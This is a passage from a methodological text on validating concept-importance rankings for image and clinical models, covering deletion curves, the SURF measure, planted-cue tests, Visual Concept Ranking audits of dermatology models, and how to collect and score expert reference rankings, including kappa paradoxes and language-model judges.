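A deletion curve tests the whole ranking, rather than one concept at a time as single interventions do. The analyst removes concepts in ranked order, without restoring any, and records the output after each removal. If the ranking is good, the output drops early and the area under the curve is small. An insertion curve starts with no concepts and adds them back from the top of the list, so a good ranking gives a large area.

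Fel and colleagues adapted both curves from tests of pixel heatmaps. To delete a concept, they set its coefficient to zero. They also removed random groups of concepts and calculated the correlation between the removed concepts' importance scores and the output. In the image network ResNet50, all three measures tended to improve towards the last layers.

The zebra classifier from the previous section shows how these curves can mislead. Its score is 8 min(1, stripes + mane) + grass + 5 tail, and the photograph scores 12. The table gives the output after zero to four steps and the average of the five values, which is a simple measure of the area.

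| Order | Deletion | Average (lower is better) | Insertion | Average (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By sensitivity: tail, grass, stripes, mane | 12, 11, 8, 8, 0 | 7.8 | 0, 1, 4, 12, 12 | 5.8 |
| By removal effect: grass, tail, stripes, mane | 12, 9, 8, 8, 0 | 7.4 | 0, 3, 4, 12, 12 | 6.2 |
| By total contribution: stripes, mane, grass, tail | 12, 12, 4, 1, 0 | 5.8 | 0, 8, 8, 11, 12 | 7.8 |
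| Stripes, grass, tail, mane | 12, 12, 9, 8, 0 | 8.2 | 0, 8, 11, 12, 12 | 8.6 |

The order by total contribution gives the best possible deletion curve, even though removing stripes alone has no effect. The last order gives the best possible insertion curve but the worst deletion curve of the four. Stripes and mane can replace each other, so removing both early improves the deletion curve, while adding the second after the first does not improve the insertion curve. Other criteria can favour yet another order. One criterion in an example by Shanklin and colleagues favours the explanation whose scores equal the drops from removing each feature alone, which here would be the second row.

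This conflict disappears in the layer just before the output, where the contributions add up. But an importance score that measures deletion is bound to do well there on a test that also uses deletion. The perfect result follows from the algebra, so it doesn't show whether setting a coefficient to zero removes the concept.

Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject deletion tests altogether for two reasons. Nobody knows which value removes a concept completely without disturbing the others, and using zero is only a convention. The altered activations may also be unlike any that real images produce, and a network can behave unpredictably on them. Kumar and Ahuja cite work in which researchers modified a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its reliance on an undesirable feature.

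These are good reasons to distrust a deletion curve by itself, but some interventions are still useful. The analyst can compare $a'$ with activations from real images that lack the concept, or replace the coefficient with its typical value in such images. If the order of the effects stays the same under several reasonable ways of removing the concept, it is less likely to be an artefact of one of them.

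### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja propose leaving the inputs and activations unchanged and testing whether the explanation is enough to reproduce the model's output. This requires a surrogate, a formula that computes the output from the concepts. They argue that earlier surrogates were so complex that some of their success in reproducing the output came from the surrogate rather than the explanation. A reader who sees five concepts and their scores cannot do a neural network's calculations mentally to work out the output.

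Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), uses a weighted sum. If $c_{i,k}$ is the amount of concept $k$ that the method for class $i$ finds in an image and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance score, the predicted class score is

$$\hat y_i=\sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\,c_{i,k}$$

SURF compares these predictions with the model's real scores over all classes. It also converts both into probabilities, $\hat p_i$ and $p_i$, and calculates $\tfrac12\sum_i|p_i-\hat p_i|$, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

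To test the measure itself, they built three explanations of known quality. The best consisted of the model's own final weights. The next kept these directions but had random importance scores, and the worst was entirely random. The table shows the error in the probabilities under SURF and two older checks, which come from the explanation methods ICE and ConceptSHAP:

| Explanation | ICE's check | ConceptSHAP's check | SURF |
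|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own weights | 0.000 | 0.865 | 0.000 |
| Random importance scores | 0.000 | 0.865 | 0.862 |
| Everything random | 0.882 | 0.125 | 0.883 |

ICE's check rebuilds the activations from the concepts and passes them through the model's last layer. This check doesn't use the importance scores, so it cannot test a ranking. ConceptSHAP's check trains a small network with a million parameters to map the concepts to the output, and it gave the random explanation the highest faithfulness score of the three.

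They then used SURF on seven methods that discover their own concepts, with five concepts per class, for a ResNet-50 that recognises objects:

| Method | Error in the probabilities | Same top class as the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

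Five of the methods usually identify the model's top class, but even the best of them gets the probabilities considerably wrong. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none is faithful. One reason they give is that most of the methods look for a class's concepts only in pictures of that class, so the concepts describe other pictures badly. Using more concepts steadily improved only MCD and HU-MCD.

These results give strong reason to doubt explanations that claim to account for the model's output, but they are weaker evidence about rankings. Doubling every importance score would keep the order the same but ruin the SURF result. CRAFT's scores are shares of the variation in the output and were not designed as weights in a sum, so its large error doesn't show that its order is wrong. SURF also cannot separate concepts that always occur together, whereas changing one of them would show which the model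 uses. SURF works only in the final layer, where a weighted sum fairly describes what the model does.

### Planting a cue in the training data

For most models, nobody knows the correct ranking. Researchers can get closer to it by training a model on data with a planted cue and checking whether the explanation method finds the cue. Kim and colleagues did this for TCAV with pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption written on it. They trained four networks with different amounts of noise in the captions. Without noise, every picture of a cab had the caption "cab". With a noise level of 0.3, each picture had a 30% chance of getting a random word instead.

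Planting a cue doesn't guarantee that the network will use it, so they then tested the networks on pictures without captions. A network that had relied on the words would do badly. They also computed TCAV scores for two concepts, the image and the caption. Their examples of the caption concept were captions with all the other pixels shuffled.

For cabs, all four networks relied more on the image, even the one whose captions were always right, and TCAV agreed. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, and so did the TCAV score for the image. (The same pictures served in a study of how people read heatmaps.)

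This was a good model for later tests, but it was small, with two concepts and four networks. Kim and colleagues rightly call their ground truth approximate, because a network that classifies pictures accurately without captions may still use captions when they are present. Putting the word "zebra" on a picture of a cab would have tested this more directly.

### Visual Concept Ranking

Janizek and colleagues ran a much larger test of this kind for their method, Visual Concept Ranking (VCR). It explains models that take pictures and text and answer in words. Its importance score is close to TCAV's, but nobody has to collect example pictures:

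1. CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text, scores how well each picture in the probe set fits each word in a long list.
2. For each word, a linear regression predicts these scores from the activations of the model under test. Its weights, scaled to length one, are the CAV.
3. The importance score is the derivative of the log-probability of an answer, such as "malignant", along the CAV, averaged over the pictures.
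4. The analyst repeats this on resampled pictures and keeps the words whose scores differ significantly from zero after a Bonferroni correction.

Ranking 20,000 words in one layer took about 60 to 90 seconds on one graphics card, only eight seconds more than ranking 500.

For the test, they drew simple pictures with eight pairs of opposite features, such as red and green, square and circle, or left and right. They retrained the 4-billion-parameter model OpenFlamingo-4B to label these pictures "positive" or "negative", and varied the correlation between a feature and the label from −1 to 1 in five steps. With ten resampled training sets for each, this gave 800 combinations of feature and model. The intervention effect was the difference in the average probability of "positive" between pictures with and without the feature. The test set contained every combination of the two features equally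 often, so the effect of one could not be mistaken for the effect of the other.

The Pearson correlation between VCR scores and intervention effects was 0.53, so the scores account for about 28% of the variation in the effects. The correlation was above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs. The other two, left/right and top/bottom, showed no significant positive correlation. The cause could be CLIP's scores for such words or the directions fitted to them. Heatmaps are better for questions about position.

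Two details weaken this result. For "empty/filled" and "striped/solid", the expected words were not significant, so the team looked at the top of the list and used "loops", "spots", "bars" and "cube" instead. An analyst who doesn't know the right answer cannot choose words this way. Each model also learned only one pair of features, so the correlation mainly shows that a feature's score rises when models depend on it more. It is much weaker evidence that VCR can correctly rank twenty concepts within one model.

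### VCR against a purely correlational analysis

A simpler method correlates CLIP's score for each word with the model's output, without using the activations, so it also works for commercial models that only return answers. It did slightly better than VCR on the test above because it doesn't have to estimate a direction from a few hundred pictures.

The correlational method fails when a cue has a different meaning in the probe set. Janizek and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses pneumonia from the lungs and ignores the marker that a hospital places in the corner of its X-rays. If the marker accompanies pneumonia in the probe set, it will also accompany the model's positive diagnoses, and the method will report it as important.

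They reproduced this with six of the feature pairs, leaving out the two about position. In each pair, one feature predicted the label perfectly in both the training and probe pictures. The other, the spurious cue, appeared in 10% of the positive and 90% of the negative training pictures, but in 80% of the positive and 20% of the negative probe pictures. A model trained on such data should treat the cue as evidence for the negative label. VCR gave the cue the correct direction in 92% of 60 models, and the correlational method in 18%. For the reliable feature, the figures were 98% and 100%.

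The gap is convincing evidence that VCR depends on the model and not only on the probe set. But 18% is not a typical error rate, because the experiment deliberately reversed the correlation. The experiment also counted as correct the direction that the training data should have produced. Some models may have learned to ignore the cue, because the other feature already predicted the label perfectly. For those models, neither direction would be correct.

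An analyst who has to use the correlational method can reduce the risk by choosing probe pictures in which the suspected cue is equally common with and without the disease.

### From purpura to ink marks

Janizek and colleagues then used VCR to study a smaller model, OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct. They asked the model whether skin lesions were malignant. Adding worked examples to the prompt made its answers more accurate for patients with darker skin and less accurate for patients with lighter skin. The researchers ranked the concepts separately for the two groups, with and without the examples.

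At least one of the concepts "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin) significantly raised the malignancy score in every setting except lighter skin with examples. The pictures that activated these concepts most strongly showed the blue and purple ink that dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy, so the model seemed to rely on the ink as a shortcut rather than on the medical sign that "purpura/petechiae" suggests.

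This led to the prediction that ink would raise the malignancy score in three of the four settings. The team generated pictures of healthy skin, drew four purple dots on each and compared the scores with and without the dots. The dots had an effect in the three predicted settings and not in the fourth. This pattern is stronger evidence than a rise alone would be, because a reaction to the unnatural look of drawn dots would probably have appeared in all four.

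The test used skin without lesions, so it doesn't show how much ink would change the diagnosis of a real lesion. All the dots were purple, so the model may respond to round marks of any colour. The team also made ten slightly rotated, shifted or cropped copies of each picture, which don't count as ten independent pictures when estimating uncertainty.

For OpenFlamingo-4B, "neck" and "hair" were among the concepts that lowered the malignancy score, and the pictures behind "hair" mostly showed scalps. Generated pictures with a face or scalp in the background did get lower scores than those with plain skin. This is weaker evidence than the dots, because adding a face or scalp changes much more than one concept. In chest X-rays, "wiring" stood for pacemaker wires and other medical devices. This is a plausible shortcut, but only the ranking and the top pictures support it, and no edit has tested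 it.

The audit worked because the team treated the ranking as a source of hypotheses. The ranked words alone would have suggested that the model looks for bleeding under the skin. (What to do when experts object to a concept that an intervention has confirmed is a separate question.)

### From synthetic data to a real model

A method that finds red squares on a grey background may not find an irregular pigment network in a photograph. Skirzyński and colleagues suggest that a finding from synthetic data should carry over to a real task that shares the mechanism behind it. They trained models to check Sudoku boards, where a single broken rule makes the board invalid, and expect the results, though not the exact accuracies, to hold for checking documents that must also meet many conditions at once. By the same reasoning, VCR's advantage over the correlational method should appear wherever a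 cue changes meaning between the training data and the probe set, but we shouldn't expect the same 92% in a hospital.

A result on synthetic images can reverse on real photographs. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) combines a classifier's answer with detected concepts and expert rules, such as "a green head and thorax, and no fuzzy body". On synthetic images, the class implied by the best rule was more accurate than the classifier's own answer for three ResNet models, by 26.7 to 46.3 percentage points. On real photographs of bees, it was less accurate for all twelve models tested, by 1.5 to 21.8 points.

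The reversal is partly due to the models' initial accuracy. One of the ResNets was right only 39% of the time on the synthetic images, so it had much room to improve, while the rules made almost no difference for the nine models that were already at least 90% accurate on those images. The photographs also created new problems, because Mirhaji and colleagues had tested their concept detectors on carefully chosen pictures, and bees in the field can hide the relevant body part or face the wrong way. An importance method that depends on such detectors would have the same difficulty.

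Removing a part from a synthetic image can leave a natural picture, which is an advantage over real photographs. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) builds on an existing set of artificial birds with six parts, including the beak, wings and tail. Because the training images include birds with missing parts, a bird without wings is not an unusual input for the model, and the drop in output after removing the wings is a fair measure of their importance. The model must be trained this way from the start, so the test can't be used on a finished model.

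Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compared nine explanation methods on bird silhouettes, on time series made from the outlines, and on tables of numbers. None was consistently faithful. On a similarity scale where 1 is perfect, the plain gradient scored 0.38 for silhouettes and 0.98 for tables. The score for tables is high largely because of how the ground truth was defined. The intervention lowered a feature by one hundredth of its range, and the effect of such a small change is nearly the same as a gradient. A benchmark that set the feature to zero could have favoured another method. Before relying on a benchmark, the analyst should check that its interventions measure what the ranking is meant to measure. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues regard such tests as a complement to evaluation in real applications.

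One compromise is to plant a cue in the real data. For the melanoma classifier, the analyst could draw ink on some of the training images, retrain several copies of the model with different correlations between ink and diagnosis, and measure each copy's reaction to ink by editing new images. A sound method should rank "ink mark" higher for copies that react more strongly to it. The test requires several training runs. Drawn ink is easier to detect than most clinical signs, so if the method misses it, its ranking of subtler concepts deserves little trust. Even if the method finds the ink, the analyst still needs to test the original model's leading concepts with separate interventions, because the retrained copies may have learned to rely on different evidence.

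## Collecting expert judgements

Interventions can show which concepts a model relies on. The analyst needs a reference ranking from experts to find out whether they would accept those concepts as evidence. The ranking's value depends on how the analyst words the question, chooses the concepts and the experts, and guards against experts approving anything that looks reasonable.

### Wording the question

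For a melanoma classifier, the analyst could ask dermatologists to rank the concepts by any of these questions:

- What should matter for this decision?
- What do you use yourself?
- What do you think the model uses?

A dermatologist who knows that models can learn shortcuts might put "ink mark" last in a list of what should matter and first in a list of what the model probably uses. Only a ranking of what should matter can serve as a standard for judging the evidence the model uses. A ranking of what dermatologists use themselves describes current practice, including their bad habits. Their guesses about the model show how well they understand it, which is useful in a user test but not here.

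Experts also need to be asked about a specific decision. *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability* examined how general practitioners in Ireland assess patients with chronic low back pain. The practitioners gave more weight to biomedical signs when judging how severe a case was, and more to motivation and self-esteem when judging the risk of future disability. An analyst who asked them only "what matters in back pain?" would get a mixture of the two rankings.

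People may also be wrong about which factors they use in their decisions. Judgement analysis avoids this problem by inferring the weights of the factors from the decisions themselves. In *Using the method of judgement analysis to address variations* (Hancock, Mason and Murphy, 2012), eight doctors decided whether to suspect heart failure in 45 patient scenarios, and the analysis could separate the factors that influenced their decisions from those that did not. The method requires a long session with every expert. According to *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, correlated signs make the weights hard to separate without many cases, and bored participants may start to judge differently. For most validations, it is enough to ask experts which factors should matter.

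### Choosing the concepts with the experts

Gamble, Jaroensri and colleagues (2021), in *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning*, used TCAV on networks that predict a tumour's receptor status from images of its tissue. They chose six concepts after discussing known or likely associations with experienced breast pathologists. They also searched more openly for features, using a program to sort tumour images into 25 clusters. Five pathologists who did not know the networks' predictions described ten images from each cluster, both in their own words and in a structured survey. Such descriptions can supply concepts that discussions with experts miss.

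In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) tested only two concepts, "polyp" and "instrument", on a network that sorts images of the digestive tract into normal and abnormal. They recommend that future studies choose concepts together with gastroenterologists. Two concepts give only one pair to compare, so there is hardly a ranking to validate.

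Experts should be able to add concepts to the list. Raimondi, Lu and colleagues (2026) allowed this in *MATCH*, which tests a program that assigns a ranked list of up to ten concepts to a scientific article. Judging by the omissions the experts reported, the program had found about 96% of the relevant concepts. This figure is probably too high, because nobody can search a vocabulary of 114,000 concepts for omissions, and Raimondi and colleagues advise caution with it. Experts who have just read ten sensible concepts may also struggle to think of an eleventh, so it is better to ask for their own concepts before showing them any list.

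Each concept on the final list needs a short definition and some of the pictures that define it for the method. Otherwise the experts and the method may rank different things under the same name.

### Getting the experts' ranking first

The experts should submit their ranking before they see the model's. Once they have seen it, they may adjust their own view to match it or find reasons why it makes sense.

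Storås and colleagues sent explanations of their network to five experienced gastroenterologists, with a questionnaire of nine questions. The explanations included ordinary heatmaps, heatmaps for single concepts, and TCAV scores. The doctors generally responded well to the TCAV plots, and the scores seemed to match what they expected. "Polyp" had a score of 1 for abnormal images, and "instrument" was not significant, which makes medical sense because instruments appear in images of both healthy and diseased patients.

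But the network did react to instruments. When the team pasted them into images without any, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 78.3% on abnormal images and rose from 94.9% to 96.7% on normal ones. The network apparently treated an instrument as a sign that the image was normal. Some of the effect could have come from instruments that covered a lesion or looked unnatural, but the doctors had still probably approved of a plot that missed this shortcut.

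Getting the experts' ranking first would have turned a general impression into a measurable comparison, though it would not have exposed the shortcut, since the experts would presumably have ranked instruments low as well. The analyst can still let experts revise their ranking after seeing the model's, provided the report includes both versions.

### Ranking, comparing, rating or sorting

| Format | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
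|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | Gives a complete order directly | Forces an order on concepts that are equally irrelevant, and becomes tiring beyond about ten |
| Paired comparison | Each choice is easy, and contradictions show where an expert is unsure | Needs 28 choices for 8 concepts and 190 for 20 |
| Rating on a scale | Fast, and shows how far apart concepts are | Experts use the scale differently, and many concepts end up tied near the top |
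| Sorting into strong, weak and none | Works for long lists and allows honest ties | Gives no order within a group |

An expert making paired comparisons may contradict themselves, for example by ranking asymmetry above streaks, streaks above the blue-white veil, and the veil above asymmetry. One such contradiction is normal, but many suggest that the concepts are nearly equal or that the expert is guessing.

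For most lists, a good compromise is to sort the concepts into groups first and then rank only those in the "strong" group. The remaining concepts stay tied. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) describes an older method that also treats all unranked items as tied.

Paired comparison also works for whole explanations. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), six clinicians each judged 36 patients. For each patient, they saw bar charts of how two prostate cancer models had used the patient's data, and chose the model they preferred. The analysis related their choices to how much the two charts differed. This is sensible because a choice between two nearly identical charts is mostly noise. But a preference for one chart doesn't show which concept caused it, so it can't replace a ranking of the concepts.

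### How many experts

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The studies included 861 clinicians in total, with a median of 10 per study and a range of 1 to 118. Only six studies used concept-based explanations, and only 18 explicitly asked clinicians to compare and rank explanation methods.

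The review rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, partly because it counts any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high-risk, however good its design. Studies with 10 to 19 clinicians could be rated moderate-risk at best. The thresholds draw on findings from other fields, such as the finding that interviews stop producing new themes after about 12 participants, and Ud Din and colleagues call them somewhat arbitrary.

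For a ranking, the necessary number depends on how well the experts agree. If $\bar\rho$ is the average rank correlation between two experts, then the combined rankings of two separate panels of $m$ experts should correlate at about

$$r_m=\frac{m\bar\rho}{1+(m-1)\bar\rho}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing. To reach 0.9, a panel needs 2 experts if $\bar\rho$ is 0.83, as in the skin-lesion example, 6 if it is 0.6, and 21 if it is 0.3. The analyst can start with five or six experts, estimate $\bar\rho$ and recruit more if necessary, though the estimate from a small panel is rough. Colleagues from one hospital may agree because they had the same teachers, so the experts should come from several places.

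The formula also assumes that the experts share a view and differ from it only by chance. Suppose three of six experts rank asymmetry first and the blue-white veil last, and the other three do the opposite. The combined ranking puts both in the middle, where none of the experts put them. Adding more experts would make this average more stable, but it would still be misleading.

A consensus meeting can clear up misunderstandings, such as what counts as a streak, but a senior colleague may also persuade the others to change their rankings. The analyst should therefore collect individual rankings before any discussion. If the experts still disagree afterwards, reporting two reference rankings is better than forcing one. Storås and colleagues, for example, asked their five gastroenterologists which type of explanation they preferred and got five different answers. One wanted no explanations during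 procedures, and another wanted three types together.

### Blinding and decoys

Experts sometimes also judge the method's list directly, for example by marking each concept as relevant or irrelevant. They should not know which method produced it, and if they compare two lists, the lists should appear in random order. In the test of the article-tagging program, 22 experts in 11 fields saw the lists from two versions side by side, with the version names hidden and the left-right order randomised for each article. Two experts judged each of 110 articles, except one that a physicist considered outside their expertise.

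Experts can still be biased when the names are hidden. All 22 experts worked for the publisher that had developed the program, so they may have wanted both versions to do well. They judged about 82% of the concepts relevant, but both lists came from the same program, so we don't know how many concepts they would have accepted in an unsuitable list. They did reject some concepts, though, and the share they judged relevant fell from about 95% at rank 1 to 70% at ranks 9 and 10.

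General approval is a serious problem because people tend to like explanations. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught chess tactics to online workers with a program that recommended moves. Participants got no explanation, an empty one such as "This move is the most advantageous", or an informative one such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The team concluded that most explanations raise satisfaction, whatever their quality. But *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that, on the same kind of task, participants with informative explanations did significantly better on test puzzles than those with empty ones.

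An explanation may raise users' confidence even when it was written for a different case. In an experiment in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), participants judged how large the error in a model's prediction was. They saw either no written explanation, one written for that prediction, or one written for a different prediction. Average confidence was 3.81 with no explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one, and accuracy was 45%, 48% and 46% in the same order. The differences in accuracy were not significant. The increase in confidence from the wrong explanation narrowly missed significance ($p=0.051$) and could not be distinguished from the increase from the right one.

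Clinicians can also like an explanation without benefiting from it. Ud Din and colleagues found that 20 of the 22 studies that measured usefulness for clinical work reported positive results. Six studies tested safety, for example by including cases the model got wrong, and only two of them reported positive results. In one of the more rigorous studies, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not significant.

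The analyst can detect general approval with decoys:

- A shuffled copy of the method's list shows whether the experts pay attention to the order.
- A list for another class or another patient shows whether they pay attention to the concepts.
- A few clearly irrelevant concepts in the method's list show whether they read every item. Suspected shortcuts such as "ink mark" are unsuitable, because the model may really use them.

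If experts approve of 80% of the concepts in the real list and 65% of those in a list for another class, the real list scores only 15 percentage points higher than a list they should have rejected.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

Kendall's $W$ measures agreement between full rankings. When experts instead assign concepts to categories such as "relevant" and "irrelevant", the usual measure is kappa:

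$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement, the share of pairs of judgements on the same item that match. $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for anything lower. Cohen's kappa is for two raters, while Fleiss' kappa allows more. To get $P_e$ for Fleiss' kappa, square each category's share of all votes and add the results (Moons and Vandervieren).

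Kappa can be low even though the experts nearly always agree. Suppose two experts judge 100 concepts and agree on 90 of them:

| | Both "relevant" | Both "irrelevant" | Disagree | $P_o$ | $P_e$ | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced list | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| One-sided list | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

The ten disagreements split evenly in both rows. In the one-sided list, each expert calls 95% of the concepts relevant. Two people who did this at random would agree 90.5% of the time, so the experts' 90% agreement is slightly below chance. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, this paradox tends to appear once one answer makes up more than about 60% of the total.

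Other coefficients define chance agreement differently. PABAK is $2P_o-1$, which gives 0.80 for both lists. Gwet's AC1 lowers the expected agreement when one answer dominates, and gives 0.89 for the one-sided list. Raimondi and colleagues reported both for this reason. Their experts agreed on 76% of the concepts, with a PABAK of 0.52 and an AC1 of 0.66. These figures imply a Fleiss' kappa of only about 0.2. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out that the verbal labels for kappa values, such as "substantial", don't apply to AC1.

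A low kappa on a one-sided list is still informative. The two experts never agreed that a concept was irrelevant, so their ratings don't show that they can recognise an irrelevant one. Decoy concepts would supply that evidence by giving the experts something to reject, which a higher coefficient can't do. The report should include $P_o$, kappa and the share of each answer, so that readers can tell whether a low kappa reflects frequent disagreement or a one-sided list.

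### Four clinicians and fifty patients

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* shows how much a small, fairly careful panel can establish. Its method explains models that predict, for example, whether a patient in intensive care will die. It finds concepts such as "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria" (very low urine output), each combining a few measurements over certain hours of a 48-hour stay.

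A language model wrote two short explanations for each of 50 patients, half of whom had a high predicted risk. One explanation used the five most important concepts, and the other used the 75 most important single measurements according to Integrated Gradients. The language model had access to the patient's full data for both.

Four specialists, each with at least ten years of experience, compared the texts in random order without knowing which was which. They judged which text better identified clinical concepts and which was more useful for deciding what to do next. After locking these answers, they saw the analysis behind each text and judged which represented its analysis more faithfully. A second language model made the same comparisons.

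| | Clinical concepts | Usefulness | Faithfulness to the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' majority (concept text / measurement text / tie) | 39 / 4 / 7 | 23 / 9 / 18 | 4 / 4 / 42 |
| Language-model judge | 33 / 15 / 2 | 32 / 18 / 0 | 15 / 11 / 24 |
| Fleiss' kappa among clinicians | 0.04 | 0.18 | −0.06 |
| Observed agreement | 53% | 48% | 36% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 51% | 36% | 40% |

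The last two rows are calculated from the published votes and kappas, with ties counted as a third category. They show the paradox. The clinicians agreed more often about clinical concepts than about usefulness, but kappa is lower for clinical concepts because 67% of the votes on them favoured the concept text.

Clinicians differed most in how often they chose ties when judging faithfulness, where one called 45 of the 50 comparisons a tie and another called none. But ties don't explain all of the low agreement. When two clinicians both chose a side on clinical concepts, they agreed 68% of the time, little more than the 64% or so expected from their overall preferences alone, so they hardly agreed on which patients were exceptions to those preferences.

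The group result for clinical concepts is strong, because a split as uneven as 39 to 4 would almost never happen if the majority had no real preference. The 23 to 9 split for usefulness is weaker evidence ($p\approx 0.02$), and one of the four clinicians was evenly divided at 22 to 22. These calculations apply to this panel, and four other clinicians might lean differently. According to the paper's appendix, the majority votes matched the language-model judge's direction on all three criteria, but they matched on only two, because the vote on the third was tied at 4 to 4.

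For any single patient, the data don't support the claim that one text is better than the other. The votes can be used to choose which kind of explanation to develop, but not to certify the explanation of a particular case.

Even the group result should be interpreted cautiously. The clinicians judged clinical concepts by whether a text described groups of measurements that change together rather than listing single abnormalities, which favours a text built from such groups. They had also rated a sample of the method's concept names for plausibility, so some may have recognised its style. For faithfulness, they judged whether each text matched its own analysis, not whether the analysis describes the predictive model.

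The names may account for much of the preference. When the researchers removed them from the input, the language-model judge's preference for the concept text fell from 33–15 to 24–23. The researchers didn't repeat this test with the clinicians.

### Language models as substitutes for experts

A language model can judge thousands of explanations in the time a specialist needs for a few. It can also rank concepts by how much they should matter according to textbooks, but a panel of practising specialists may know things that aren't in textbooks.

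In the intensive-care study, the average Cohen's kappa between the language-model judge and the individual clinicians was −0.03, −0.01 and 0.08 on the three criteria, which is about the agreement expected by chance. The judge's overall verdict still matched the majority's on two criteria, but coin flips would match on both a quarter of the time. This is therefore weak evidence that the judge can replace the panel, even for overall verdicts.

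The judge's choices also depended on wording. When a language model first summarised each patient's single measurements as concepts, the judge chose the resulting text over the concept text by 39 to 11. The researchers used models from different companies for writing and judging because a model may favour its own style, but this doesn't prevent a general preference for fluent summaries.

Before relying on such a judge, the analyst should calibrate it on a random sample that several experts have also judged:

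1. Give the judge the same question, definitions and answer options as the experts, including ties.
2. Run each comparison twice with the order reversed, and count how often the verdict changes.
3. Include the decoys. A judge that approves of a list for the wrong class is unsuitable.
4. Compare the judge's agreement with each expert to the experts' agreement with one another, on individual cases as well as in total.

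The sample can also correct the judge's average bias. Suppose the judge approves of 70% of 1,000 concepts. On a random sample of 100 of the 1,000, the judge approves of 72% and the experts approve of 60%. The judge's approval rate is 12 percentage points higher than the experts', so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 is 58%.

The correction gives a more precise estimate than the 100 expert judgements alone only if the judge and the experts tend to approve of the same concepts. If their verdicts on individual concepts are unrelated, the judge adds noise.

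## What agreement and disagreement with experts mean

When a method's ranking closely matches the experts', it can mean that the model relies on the evidence experts use and that the method has described the model correctly. But a method that ignored the model and copied its ranking from a textbook would match just as well. Agreement depends both on whether the ranking describes the model and on whether the model reasons as experts do, and a single coefficient can't separate the two.

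Disagreement with experts is as ambiguous as agreement. According to *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), an explanation that looks unreasonable may reflect a flaw in the model or in the explanation method. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) adds that people's prior knowledge is independent of the model, so comparing explanations with it unfairly marks down a faithful explanation of a model that works in an unusual way.

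Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, showed that an explanation can move closer to expert opinion without describing the model any better. They trained networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour, with and without an extra training goal that keeps heatmaps consistent when an image is flipped or cropped. With the extra goal, the hottest point of the heatmap lay inside the radiologists' outline of the tumour in 36% of images, compared with 27% without it. The training did not use the outlines. Three tests of how well the heatmaps described the model, which removed or restored parts of the image, gave mixed results. One score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, one worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 (lower is better), and one stayed at 0.57. The study covers heatmaps from one dataset and one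 random seed, so it doesn't show how often this happens with concept rankings.

### Four cases

The analyst can separate the two questions by asking both of them about each concept near the top of the list:

| Do interventions confirm the concept? | Do experts accept it? | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model relies on accepted evidence | Keep the concept and check that its influence is not far too large or too small |
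| Yes | No | The model relies on a shortcut, or on a real signal that experts don't know | Leave the explanation alone and test the model on data where the cue no longer accompanies the label |
| No | Yes | The list is plausible but may not describe the model | Don't present the concept as the model's reason, and look for a weakness in the intervention or the ranking |
| No | No | The explanation method has probably made a mistake | Repair the ranking before judging the model |

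It is better to check a ranking against experts for each concept than for the list as a whole. *ConceptSMILE* (2026), which masks regions of medical images and records how the concept scores change, found that its explanations were much more faithful for some concepts than for others.

The analyst should decide in advance what counts as confirmation. Shanklin and colleagues attribute conflicts between faithfulness tests to different assumptions about what the explanation means, which comparisons are relevant and how to combine the results. For the melanoma classifier, the rule might be that adding ink must raise the predicted probability by an average of at least 0.05 more than a placebo edit does, across 200 images.

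Rejection by experts also needs a definition. A low rank isn't necessarily a rejection, and neither is one expert's omission of a concept. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that ambiguous tasks can have several valid explanations, so no single reference should be definitive. The analyst could count a concept as rejected if most of the panel say it is not evidence for the decision.

### Plausible but unconfirmed

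Problems are easiest to miss when experts accept a concept that interventions don't confirm. People usually investigate when an expert objects but tend to stop once an expert approves, and often nobody has run the intervention.

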